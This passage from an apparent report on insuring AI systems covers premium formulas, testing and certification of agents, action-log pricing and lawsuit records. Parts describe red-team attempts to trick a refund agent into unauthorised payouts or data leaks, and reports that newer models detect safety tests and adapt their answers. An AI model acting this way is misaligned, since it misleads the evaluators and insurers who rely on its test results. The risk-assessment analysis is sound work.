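The extra 15 per cent covers expenses and profit. The 6 per cent is the insurer's yearly cost of capital, a rate from European insurance regulation. In the invented example, the same limits and formula give premiums of about $1.24 million at threshold A and $680,000 at B. The hospital would save $560,000 in premium by choosing B but spend $720,000 more on false alarms, so the lower premium would not be enough reason to switch.

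For the mammography firms, the premium comes to roughly $1.3 million a year in screening and $340,000 in diagnosis. These premiums are 24 and 20 per cent above expected payments, close to the 22 to 32 per cent that US medical liability insurers charge above expected claims and handling costs. The similarity makes the loading plausible but doesn't test the estimate of expected claims.

The paper also tests a more cautious rule, which sets the premium at 1.15 times the CVaR of payments. The screening premium then rises to about $3.1 million, although the AI, the patients and the claims are the same. An outsider who estimated expected claims from the premium but assumed the wrong rule would be off by a factor of more than two.

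Insurance benefits firms that already use the threshold with the lowest CVaR. Their gain equals 8.3 per cent of their CVaR in screening and 6.6 per cent in diagnosis. They pay more in premiums than they expect to receive in claims, but they can hold less capital. There is no capital rule for AI liability, so Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki borrow from bank regulation and assume that a firm holds capital of four times its CVaR without insurance, and 3.2 times its remaining CVaR with it. If the multiple stayed at four with insurance, the gains would shrink to 2.7 per cent in screening and 0.4 per cent in diagnosis.

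The insurer can also require the firm to use the threshold with the lowest CVaR. For a firm that had been maximising accuracy in diagnosis, the total gain is 105 per cent of the CVaR at the required threshold, or about $10.5 million a year, mostly because the firm misses fewer cancers. But a screening firm that had been minimising expected loss is worse off by 4.2 per cent, or about $900,000 a year. It has to recall 16 per cent of women instead of 0.8 per cent, and the extra follow-up costs more than the firm saves on capital. The paper suggests letting such firms choose their threshold and adjusting the premium to match.

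### How much depends on the assumed claims

Because mammography AI has no litigation history, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki take claim sizes from malpractice records and use judgement to estimate how often each type of scenario occurs. They also adjust the multipliers for the worst scenarios so that the spread of claims matches malpractice statistics. With this adjustment, the best screening threshold flags 16 per cent of women, and choosing the threshold that maximises accuracy instead raises CVaR by 77 per cent. Without it, those figures are 2.9 per cent and 19 per cent.

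The chance that a missed cancer leads to a paid claim matters even more. If it were 0.5 per cent, the best threshold would flag 2.7 per cent of women. At 20 per cent, the paper's stress test, it would flag 71 per cent.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar calculation for language models used in medical diagnosis. It multiplies an average malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, to get a cost of about $1,000 per error. This implies one lawsuit for every 500 errors, whereas the mammography study assumes one paid claim for every 50 missed cancers. Some of the difference is probably real, since a missed cancer is worse than most diagnostic errors. Even so, an underwriter who used the wrong rate would misjudge the cost of an error by a factor of ten, however carefully they tested the AI.

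The study also fixes the number of claims at its average, though claim sizes vary between scenarios. For diagnosis, the average is 0.3 missed-cancer claims a year, so the simulated insurer pays three-tenths of a claim every year. A real insurer would have no such claim in about three years out of four and at least one in the others. The authors acknowledge that letting the number of claims vary randomly would make the insurer's bad years worse. In the hospital example, where every claim costs $1 million, fixing the number of claims would remove the bad years, and A would look better on both measures.

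The scenarios also cap the size of a claim, at about $8 million in the screening scenario. A cap may be reasonable for mammograms, but some catastrophic losses may not have a finite average.

The study charges the AI provider the $1,191 that health plans spend on follow-up care after a false alarm, as if the provider and the hospital were one firm. A provider that paid only for lawsuits would expect to lose about $15 per false alarm. It would then want to flag any woman with more than roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of cancer and leave others to pay for the tests.

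### Enforcing the threshold

An insurer can check a threshold more easily than a doctor's caution, because the threshold is a single number in a configuration file. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that the firm sign its configuration and log the score and threshold for every decision. The insurer could then audit the logs and refuse claims from decisions made at any threshold other than the signed one.

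These checks would verify the number but not the error rate. After a software update, the same score may correspond to a different chance of cancer. If the AI flags 71 per cent of cases, radiologists may start to dismiss its warnings.

The model also includes the option of having a radiologist review some of the examinations, at about $35 each in screening. On the assumption that reviewing every case would prevent half of the losses, the saving in premium alone would justify reviewing a third of screening examinations and 46 per cent of diagnostic ones. If the firm also counts its uninsured losses and the cost of its capital, it should review them all. The premium gives a weaker incentive because it covers only a small part of what errors cost the firm.

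### How long a contract should last

The basic model assumes stable conditions during the policy. In an extension, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki let the AI get steadily worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. The insurer sets the premium at the start, so a longer contract leaves more risk unpriced, while a shorter one means paying more often to reassess and retrain the AI.

If renewal costs C and the yearly cost of the extra risk grows by s each year, the best contract length is √(2C ÷ s) years. With a renewal cost of $50,000 and growth of $10,000 a year, the contract should last about 3.2 years. If s were four times as large, the contract should last half as long.

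In the mammography study, renewal costs 5 per cent of the initial CVaR. When the AI's ability to separate the two groups declines by about 10 per cent a year, the best contract lasts 25 months in screening and 32 in diagnosis. When it declines at a 60 per cent annual rate, the best contract lasts 11.5 months in screening and 25 in diagnosis. Adjusting the threshold as the AI gets worse reduces the extra risk, but only retraining removes it.

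The formula is the reason the diagnostic contract never needs renewing under fast decline and regular adjustment. The curve for the diagnostic AI can't represent a system below a certain quality, so the modelled system eventually stops getting worse. The screening AI has no such floor, and after three years of fast decline it is barely better than chance.

Real systems may not decline so smoothly. Models for credit, fraud detection and healthcare can degrade unpredictably on newer cases, according to *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026). Operators may also be slow to notice, because they often don't know the true outcomes yet. They watch for changes in the input data instead, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes these changes as only weakly correlated with loss of performance. Such delays would be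 a problem for another of Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's suggestions, a contract that comes up for renewal when performance falls below a set level.

AI agents can change even faster, and greater capability can make them riskier. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks coding agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and customers are likely to trust agents with larger jobs.

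### Systems that write or act

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki leave generative AI to future research. Although a chatbot doesn't choose between two answers, its operator can still set a threshold by passing a question to a person when the chatbot's answer is too likely to be wrong. If having a person answer costs $5 per question and a wrong refund answer costs $250 on average, the operator should pass on any question the chatbot has more than a 2 per cent chance of getting wrong. This requires a reliable estimate of that chance and a meaningful average cost per error. Wrong answers about refunds may have such an average, but an error by a chatbot that answers questions on any subject could lead to a $50 refund or a defamation suit.

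*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size up to a fixed maximum. The method sets a threshold that keeps the average loss, such as factual errors or excess cost in dollars, below a target on new cases. For an insurer, the policy limit could serve as the maximum. The standard version in effect adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss to the test set. So with 999 test cases and a $1 million limit, it can't guarantee an average loss below $1,000 per case, even if none of the test cases caused a loss.

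*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to CVaR. Its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the test cases, and losses to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. The total cost of a mammogram reader's mistakes does not meet the second condition, because lowering the threshold reduces the cost of missed cancers but raises the cost of false alarms. An insurer that covered only missed cancers could still use the method.

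Any of the many steps an agent takes may cause a loss, so Xu and colleagues apply the same comparison of costs to each action. A person should review an action if the review costs less than the expected claims it avoids. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deleting a database worth $200,000, a review that reliably catches the mistake is worth up to $2,000. But the same agent may be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial firm, so an insurer can't price it from the model alone. Xu and colleagues had no claims history for agents either, and calculated losses from rules they wrote themselves. They conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable as such, and that an insurer should cover an agent only in a defined role, with limited permissions and a record of comparable tasks.

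## Audits, attack tests and action logs used to price AI agents and misuse

An insurer that covers an AI agent in a defined role has to find out what the agent can do in that role. An agent connected to an airline's payment system can send a passenger a refund the airline never offered, while a chatbot without that access can only promise one. The cost of an agent's mistakes depends on which systems it can reach, how much it can spend and how soon someone notices them.

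### What the underwriter asks

Trout and colleagues suggest asking first how the company uses the agent: whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people oversee it, whether it works with other agents, and how open-ended its task is. Even with the same model and safeguards, an agent that trades shares for a brokerage can lose far more than one that summarises documents for a law firm.

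Under a common guideline, the "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of three powers: handling input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An airline agent that reads passengers' emails, looks up bookings and pays refunds has all three, so someone who manipulated it could reach both the data and the money. If a person had to approve every reply and refund, the agent would have only two. An underwriter can use the agent's settings to check whether it follows the rule, without knowing its error rate.

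Trout and colleagues expect some of the most useful answers to be about who is responsible for AI risk, what that person has the power to do, and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. They would also ask for incident logs and how often human reviewers override the agent. A very low override rate may mean that the agent is very good or that reviewers have stopped reading its output.

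Underwriters also want test results because applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and an annual form describes the system on only one day of the year.

### Four kinds of test

For the airline's refund agent, the main tests would look like this:

| Test | What the tester does | What the underwriter learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives the underlying model a standard set of tasks | How it compares with other models |
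| Performance evaluation | Sends the agent realistic refund requests | How often it fails in normal use |
| Red teaming | Tries to trick the agent into paying out or leaking data | How much damage an attacker could do |
| Fault injection, or chaos testing | Makes the fare database return wrong prices | Whether the system stops, alerts staff or pays anyway |

Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments", useful for comparing models and spotting trends but less useful for pricing one company's agent. Other tests examine the whole system, including its instructions, tools and safeguards. These tests should also run over long conversations, because a model that at first refuses an improper request may comply by the tenth attempt.

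A test reveals more when the applicant gives the tester more access. Trout and colleagues recommend clearly lower premiums for applicants that allow more access. This discount rewards openness rather than safety, but it may reduce adverse selection if the companies with the most to hide refuse access.

### Certification under AIUC-1

A certificate could save each insurer from repeating this work. The best-documented one for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has an AIUC employee as its lead author. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's Rune Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security certification that start-ups use to win corporate customers' trust.

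The July 2026 version contains 51 requirements. AIUC supplied it with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. Some of the provisions require documents, such as a plan for dealing with harmful outputs, and others require technical limits, such as a list of tools the agent may use. Six require outside testing at least every three months, covering attacks, harmful answers, off-topic answers, false information, misuse of tools and risks specific to the customer.

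In AIUC's example, an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor checks the agent's tool settings, transaction limits and records of past actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The company using the agent, rather than the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The certification process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, one of the accredited audit firms. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company close them and then run the technical tests. An outside auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors must examine production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

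A certificate can still cover less than a buyer assumes. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society. For example, the two requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm are to "implement or document" guardrails. An underwriter worried about such misuse would want to know whether a company implemented the guardrails or documented them.

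For pricing, the test results behind the certificate are more useful than knowing that the system passed. Trout and colleagues hope for a score like the one US property insurers use for local fire services, which runs from 0 to 105.5 and affects premiums in the area. They expect insurers to learn from early audits which controls reduce losses and which tests predict claims. Until then, someone has to choose the weights in an AI score by judgement.

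### Turning the answers into a premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

They don't put numbers into it. The invented values below are for the airline's refund agent.

| Term | Where the figure comes from | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents and attack tests | $500 per loss | |
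| Probability | Performance evaluations, later claims | 1 loss per 10,000 requests | |
| Exposure | Amount of use | 100,000 requests a year | $5,000 |
| System | Safeguards and design | 0.85 | $4,250 |
| Sector | Industry and its regulation | 1.5 | $6,375 |
| Accumulation | Risk of many policyholders failing together | 1.2 | $7,650 |
| Profit margin | Insurer's target | 10 per cent | $8,500 |

The first three terms give the expected loss. Underwriters can often estimate severity from losses that people cause, since a defamatory statement or a data breach costs much the same whether an employee or an agent is responsible. To estimate probability, they can use a performance evaluation in place of claims records. The evaluation measures the specific system as it is now, whereas claims records average over many systems, some of them obsolete.

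The system term lowers the premium for good safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25 per cent in cyber insurance and about 40 per cent in nuclear insurance. They would give more credit to a defence that keeps untrusted text separate from the agent's instructions by design than to a filter that tries to recognise attacks, because an inventive attacker may get past the filter. The sector term is higher for finance than for managing a shop's stock. They consider the accumulation term the most uncertain.

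The formula is a reasonable checklist, but multiplying so many estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the six estimates were 30 per cent too high, the premium would be nearly five times too high. The system term can also count safeguards twice. If the testers measured the error rate with all safeguards switched on, that rate already reflects them, and a further 15 per cent discount makes the premium too low. The formula also has no separate term for expenses, although quarterly attack tests could cost a good deal compared with an $8,500 premium.

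Multiplying by exposure also assumes that twice as many requests bring twice as many losses. This is plausible for ordinary errors but less so for theft, because a single thief can keep making requests until one succeeds.

### Why misuse is harder to price than error

Passengers who ask an AI agent about refunds don't choose their questions to exploit its weaknesses, so an error rate measured on a fair sample of their requests should also hold for next month's requests. Attackers do look for weaknesses, and they change their approach when it stops working.

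Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get an unauthorised refund from an airline's AI agent and succeeds five times. If these were ordinary requests, the underwriter could use a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. But an attacker who automates 500 independent attempts at that rate has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked until somebody notices, and may tell others. The number of successful thefts in a year depends on how many people try, what they stand to gain and how quickly the airline reacts, none of which the red team measured.

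This is why Trout and colleagues use performance evaluations to estimate probability and red teaming to estimate severity. If the testers extract the whole passenger database, the underwriter knows that a loss of that size is possible, but has to estimate its frequency another way, usually by judgement. If the leak would cost $1 million and the underwriter thinks it will happen between once every 500 years and once every 20, the expected loss is between $2,000 and $50,000 a year.

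Red teaming can show that a loss could reach at least a certain size, but it can't establish the upper bound on severity that Trout and colleagues also claim for it, because a failed attack shows only that those testers did not succeed with the time and access they had. Fixed limits outside the agent's control provide a more reliable cap. If the payment system refuses any refund above $500 and stops after 100 refunds a day, a thief can take at most $50,000 a day this way, even if the agent is completely fooled. There is no comparable cap on the harm from leaked data.

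Insurance can also make attacks more frequent, since cover against crime can encourage crime, as Trout and colleagues note. An extortionist may demand more from a company whose insurer will pay. Last year's attack rate can therefore be too low an estimate once a policy is sold.

Insurers can avoid part of this problem by excluding misuse. Xu and colleagues propose a contract that would not cover losses caused by people who manipulate the agent, unless the policyholder had carried out specified input checks and the provider had accepted the remaining risk by contract. The premium for such a policy would mainly reflect the agent's own mistakes.

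### Pricing from action logs

Xu and colleagues price one job at a time, based on the customer, the type of task and the agent's log, which records each action the agent takes.

The method first scores each action. Its main ingredient is how hard the action is to undo, on a scale from 0 for reading a file, through 0.1 for editing a file with a saved history and 0.9 for a completed payment, to 1 for a permanent deletion. It multiplies this number by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the job the action comes, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The score for the whole job is 60 per cent of the average action score plus 40 per cent of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. An S-shaped curve turns that score into a probability of a claim. The expected payment is then

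expected payment = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)],

where p is the probability of a claim, v a discount for losses that are hard to trace to the agent, and ρ the share the policyholder keeps. The last part is the payment after the deductible D and up to the limit C, averaged over possible losses S. If the insurer would pay $100,000 for a deleted database, p is 1 per cent, v is 0.9 and ρ is 20 per cent, the expected payment is $720.

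In the paper's worked example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero because they only read or check things. The fix scores 0.081. The database update, which the agent makes without a trial run, scores 0.621 and raises the estimated chance of failure from 6 to about 22 per cent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

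Few companies would pay that much to insure one repair. An engineer's review, which Xu and colleagues price at $80, is much better value, and their rule would raise an alert at the database update. In this case, the log is more useful for deciding when to call a person than for setting a premium.

The price in the example also depends heavily on details of the scoring. The example counts only the riskiest action, though the riskiest fifth of ten actions would be two. Averaging those two would give a failure probability of 13 per cent instead of 22. The premium includes a charge for the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which the paper puts at $18,327. But if 22 per cent of jobs fail at an average cost of $29,200, the worst 5 per cent must cost at least $29,200 on average, and the premium should be at least $15,600.

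### What the experiments measured and what they assumed

With no closed claims to use, Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated jobs and on real logs with invented losses.

| Result | What was real | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 | Nothing in the 25,000 simulated jobs | Failure rates, logs, customers and losses |
| Losses in the worst 5 per cent of cases fell by 72 per cent | 1,000 logs of coding agents at work | Customers, losses and the effect of a review |
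| An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged | The logs and the expert's judgement | The labels, filled in beforehand |
| The score ranked failed jobs above successful ones 64 per cent of the time | 5,000 logs and whether each task failed | Any link between failed tasks and insured losses |

The pricing error is the gap between the price and the job's true expected loss, which is known because the jobs were simulated. The simulation gave each job a hidden probability of failure and generated a log from it, with some random noise. The method's estimates ranked the jobs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948. The formula can therefore recover a signal that the simulation put into the logs, but real logs may contain a much weaker one.

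Some of the improvement doesn't require logs. The $17,700 error is for an insurer that charges every customer the same price, whatever the agent does. In the simulation, expected claims average about $75,200 for a financial job, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents. If every customer pays the average of these four, $19,900, a document customer overpays by $19,600 and a financial customer underpays by $55,300. This matches the subsidies of $17,000 to $20,000 and up to $55,000 that Xu and colleagues report. An insurer could remove these subsidies, on average, by asking each customer what the agent is for. Xu and colleagues found that pricing by customer and task reduced the error, though by less than adding the log did.

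The 72 per cent cut comes from real coding logs, but the jobs had no paying customers and caused no insured losses. The researchers assigned each log to a type of customer and calculated a loss from their rules. Without intervention, losses in the worst 5 per cent of cases averaged about $11,000. Reviewing the 18.8 per cent of jobs where a review seemed worth its cost reduced that average to $3,069. A simpler rule, which intervened at every deletion, database command or financial action, affected 25.7 per cent of jobs and reduced the average to $5,018.

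The researchers assumed that a review prevents a fixed share of the loss, and did not interrupt any agents to test this. They also used the same loss estimates to choose which jobs to review and to calculate the benefit. Under these conditions, a selective review rule was almost certain to look good. To measure the real effect, an insurer would have to review a random half of the risky actions on live systems and compare the losses from the two halves.

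The expert check has a similar weakness. The reviewer saw labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement easier. The reviewer found the reason given for a loss fully convincing in only 53.7 per cent of cases and partly convincing in the rest, and did not test whether the dollar amounts were right.

Of the four tests, only the ranking test compares the score with actual outcomes. A neural network trained on the logs ranked failed jobs above successful ones 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The logs therefore contain some information about failure, but far less than in the simulation. Failing a task is also different from causing a loss. An agent can fail to fix a bug without harming anyone, or fix it but delete the customer's files in the process. In customer service, Xu and colleagues found signs that the relationship can even reverse, because an agent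 blocked by company policy does very little and still fails.

The scoring can miss leaks because it gives reading a score of zero, on the grounds that reading changes nothing. An agent that opens passengers' records and shows them to the wrong person may leave a log that looks almost harmless. Of the 10,037 public cyber incidents that the researchers sorted by type of loss, 93.1 per cent involved exposure of private data or secrets.

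Even with better information about each job, the simulated insurer's premiums often didn't cover its costs. When the premium included 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, as in the database example, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8 per cent of simulations. Raising the multiple to 1 increased that share to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought cover.

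### Why the agent needs a bounded role

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many logs an insurer needs before log-based pricing reliably beats a single price for the product. Leaving out a constant and some slowly growing terms, the number is

n ≈ B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ².

Here B is the largest possible claim, R is the limit on the size of the numbers that describe a log, d is the count of those numbers, and Δ is how much knowing the log improves the price. A defined role keeps d finite because it fixes which features the insurer records and how long a job can run. With 20 features and at most 50 actions, d is no more than 1,000. If an agent may use any tool for any purpose, d has no such limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite number of logs will be enough.

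The formula also shows why rare, large claims are a problem. If the largest possible claim doubles and the logs are no better at predicting it, the insurer needs 16 times as many logs.

Xu and colleagues accept that an insurer could still reduce a general-purpose agent's logs to a fixed set of features, but they object, partly on contractual grounds. A claims adjuster couldn't check why the insurer had put an action in one risk class rather than another, and the customer wouldn't know which activities the policy covered.

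The theorem assumes that the logs are independent and come from the same source. A new version of the model changes the source, and Xu and colleagues say that a major upgrade should lead to new underwriting or a revised premium. If developers release upgrades every few months, an insurer may never collect enough logs from one version. Attackers also break the assumption because they adapt to the agent's behaviour. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that one price is more accurate than another, and the more accurate price may still be too low to cover the claims.

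### How far a test score can support a price

Two competent testers can reach different scores for the same agent. If one chooses simple refund requests and finds one loss in 10,000, and another includes more disputed cases and finds one in 4,000, the premium in the earlier example rises from $8,500 to $21,250. Both results may be correct for the requests tested. Scores can also go out of date. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions and a different group of customers. A company might make several of these changes between quarterly tests.

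Trout and colleagues propose frequent retesting and, later, using data from the companies that host the models, such as which version a customer runs, which tools its agent calls and whether its safety filters are on. An insurer can also give all applicants the same test. If those with riskier agents score worse, it can charge them more and limit adverse selection, even if the test misestimates everyone's loss rate by a factor of three. It would need claims data to correct the overall level of its estimates, which is what outsiders most want to know when they try to infer risk from prices.

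The people who produce the scores may also have something to sell. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whom the vendors choose. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that if the company certified agents too leniently, it would lose money on them.

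That reply has some force, since a rating agency did not have to cover the bonds it misjudged. Its strength depends on what share of the claims AIUC bears itself and how soon they arrive. Outside auditors help with the documents and settings, and BSI, the British standards body, which offers the certificate to customers, describes the result on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page as "credible, independent evidence". But the attack tests, which matter most for severity, are AIUC's own, and its staff have already helped the company being tested prepare for them. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or methods could produce "correlated false confidence". An insurer could reduce the problem by having a firm with no stake in the sale repeat a random sample of the tests.

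OpenAI says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so may give the answers that evaluators appear to expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute has found in its own tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

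If a model behaves better in tests than in use, an insurer that relies on those tests will set the premium too low. Selling more policies won't average out the error, because every customer using that model has the same inflated score. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, for example by making a fake payment system respond like a real one. They can also rely less on the model's account of itself. AIUC recommends favoring records of an agent's actions over its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision.

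Logs of real work largely avoid the problem because there is no test for the agent to recognise. But like tests, they are a much better guide to common errors than to rare, ruinous ones.

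## What incident, lawsuit and claims records show

Insurers usually price from past losses, and some of the large losses that tests miss have already happened. An underwriter can look for these losses in public incident databases, court filings, insurers' own claims files and older claims over similar mistakes by people.

### What the records leave out

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that volunteers build mostly from news reports. TechRound reports that it has 346 entries for 2025, including 179 that involve deepfakes. The database doesn't include failures that nobody notices or that companies keep quiet. Atherton (2025) notes in one of the database's roundups that some new entries describe older events that had only just surfaced, so the count for a recent year can keep rising after the year ends.

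Incident databases also seldom record what a failure cost. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traced the legal and financial consequences of five kinds of serious incident, such as lawyers citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. The researchers relied on the news articles attached to each database entry, and marked a consequence as not reported if the articles didn't mention one.

Court filings often state how much the plaintiff wants, but a confidential settlement hides how much the defendant paid. The mix of failures in court also differs from the mix in incident records. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared AIID entries with US federal court opinions. About 26 per cent of the incidents were failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 per cent of incidents, while similar topics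 made up 5 per cent of opinions. Ordinary errors, which performance tests measure best, may therefore rarely lead to a federal court opinion.

Insurers' claims files show what they paid, but the files are private and leave out uninsured losses and those below the deductible. The files also may not identify which losses involved AI. If an airline's AI agent leaks passenger records, the insurer may file the claim as an ordinary data breach. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their AI incident data, as cyber insurers do through CyberAcuView.

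Companies that merely use AI are the most likely to buy cover, but public records mostly describe other companies. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. An airline with a chatbot faces different risks from a developer that authors sue over its training data.

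### Incidents per unit of use

A count of incidents means little without a measure of how much the technology is used. Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar measure for the most capable general-purpose AI from 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series. One counts AIID entries involving generative AI, and another counts lawsuits in a George Washington University database. The other two use data from OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, based on content moderation, banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. Each series is meant to start at 1 in 2023.

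By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so

incidents per unit of use = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196.

That is a fall of about 80 per cent in two years. The paper rounds yearly growth to 100 per cent for incidents and 350 per cent for usage, which gives almost the same fall, since (2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.198.

To check the result, the researchers removed series one or two at a time. Removing any single series left the 2025 ratio between 11.2 and 30.9 per cent of its 2023 level, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception removed both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, which contain little data for 2023.

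However, some of these figures can't be the simple averages the paper describes. If four series average 3.77, removing one can raise the average to at most 4 × 3.77 ÷ 3 = 5.03, but the paper reports 5.94 without the AIID. The treatment of missing 2023 data may explain the difference. The general direction is the same either way, because AIID entries roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled while business spending on model access grew 25-fold.

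The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about an eighth. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at detecting violations, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

The researchers also have doubts about their own index, which has only three yearly data points and mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked and unproven allegations. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the paper is mainly about business agents, and companies have reasons to hide failures. The researchers also suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. To explain the whole fall, the share of incidents recorded would have to drop to about a fifth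 of its 2023 level, which seems unlikely, but a smaller drop could explain part of it.

Even if the 80 per cent figure is right, the expected loss per unit of use may not have fallen. The index does not include costs, and the expected loss would be unchanged if the average incident had become five times as expensive.

### Counting lawsuits

*Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, by Hill and Pocock, found just over 700 US AI lawsuits in total from 2020 to 2025, with filings up 137 per cent in the last year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced the paper with MIT and Testudo, a company that sells insurance against generative AI lawsuits. This is the closest documented count to a figure in circulation, that US consumers filed about 800 AI lawsuits in 2025 alone, 140 per cent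 more than in 2024. The figure of 800 has no plausible source, though the growth rate does: valley.town, a Korean newsletter, attributes a 140 per cent rise in AI lawsuits to the Chinese news service Cailian Press.

The total for 2025 alone must be much lower than 800. Filings rose by 59 per cent in 2024, 137 per cent in 2025 and 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025. If these are growth rates for yearly filings, there were about 42 suits in 2024, 27 in 2023 and 9 in 2021 for every 100 in 2025. With estimates for 2020 and 2022 added, roughly half of the total, or 350 suits, would date from 2025. The largest group, at 11.9 per cent, is patent infringement, followed by copyright at 11.2 per cent, so the suits are not all consumer suits.

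Growth rates are also unstable over short periods. Testudo reported that filings rose 23 per cent from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2025, but 81 per cent in January to April (Insurance Edge, *US News*, 2025). If the 2024 suits were spread evenly over those months, filings in April 2025 must have been about three and a half times those of April 2024.

Databases differ more on the number of suits than on the trend. Trout and colleagues counted 173 generative AI suits from 2023 to 2025, after removing duplicates and filtering by keyword. Gallagher Re's growth rates imply about 590 for the same years. But suits roughly tripled in one database and nearly quadrupled in the other.

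Counting lawsuits is a poor way to measure frequency. In October 2026, eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI over alleged harm to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and repeated long passages word for word. A database could count them as eight events or one. A class action on behalf of thousands of people also counts as one event.

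Lawsuits can increase even as AI becomes safer. If suits grew by 137 per cent in a year when usage grew by 350 per cent, suits per unit of use fell by almost half. An insurer that charged a fixed premium per firm would still have lost money, because a typical customer would have used AI four and a half times as much and faced more than twice as many suits.

### From C$812 to $1.5 billion

Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, citing the progression from invented refund policies to wrongful-death suits. The best-known cases are at very different stages, so their dollar figures aren't directly comparable.

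| Case | Latest reported stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger against Air Canada | Decided in 2024 | About C$812 awarded |
| Wolf River Electric against Google | Allegation, July 2026 | At least $110 million sought |
| Suits over harm to users of Character.AI | Several settlements since January 2026 | Not public |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar suits in California | Allegations, with about a dozen suits coordinated in February 2026 | Undecided |
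| Authors against Anthropic | Settlement, final approval in July 2026 | $1.5 billion |

The tribunal's award in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) includes interest and fees. It is the only one of these amounts that a tribunal or court set after hearing the dispute.

Wolf River, a US solar installer, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, contained false claims about its business practices. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) puts Wolf River's claim at $110 million. A liability insurer has to set money aside before the verdict. If it thought Google had a 5 per cent chance of having to pay the full sum, it would reserve $5.5 million, and at 30 per cent it would reserve $33 million, plus legal fees in both cases. Until the case ends, the loss recorded in the insurer's data depends mostly on a lawyer's opinion of the likely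 outcome.

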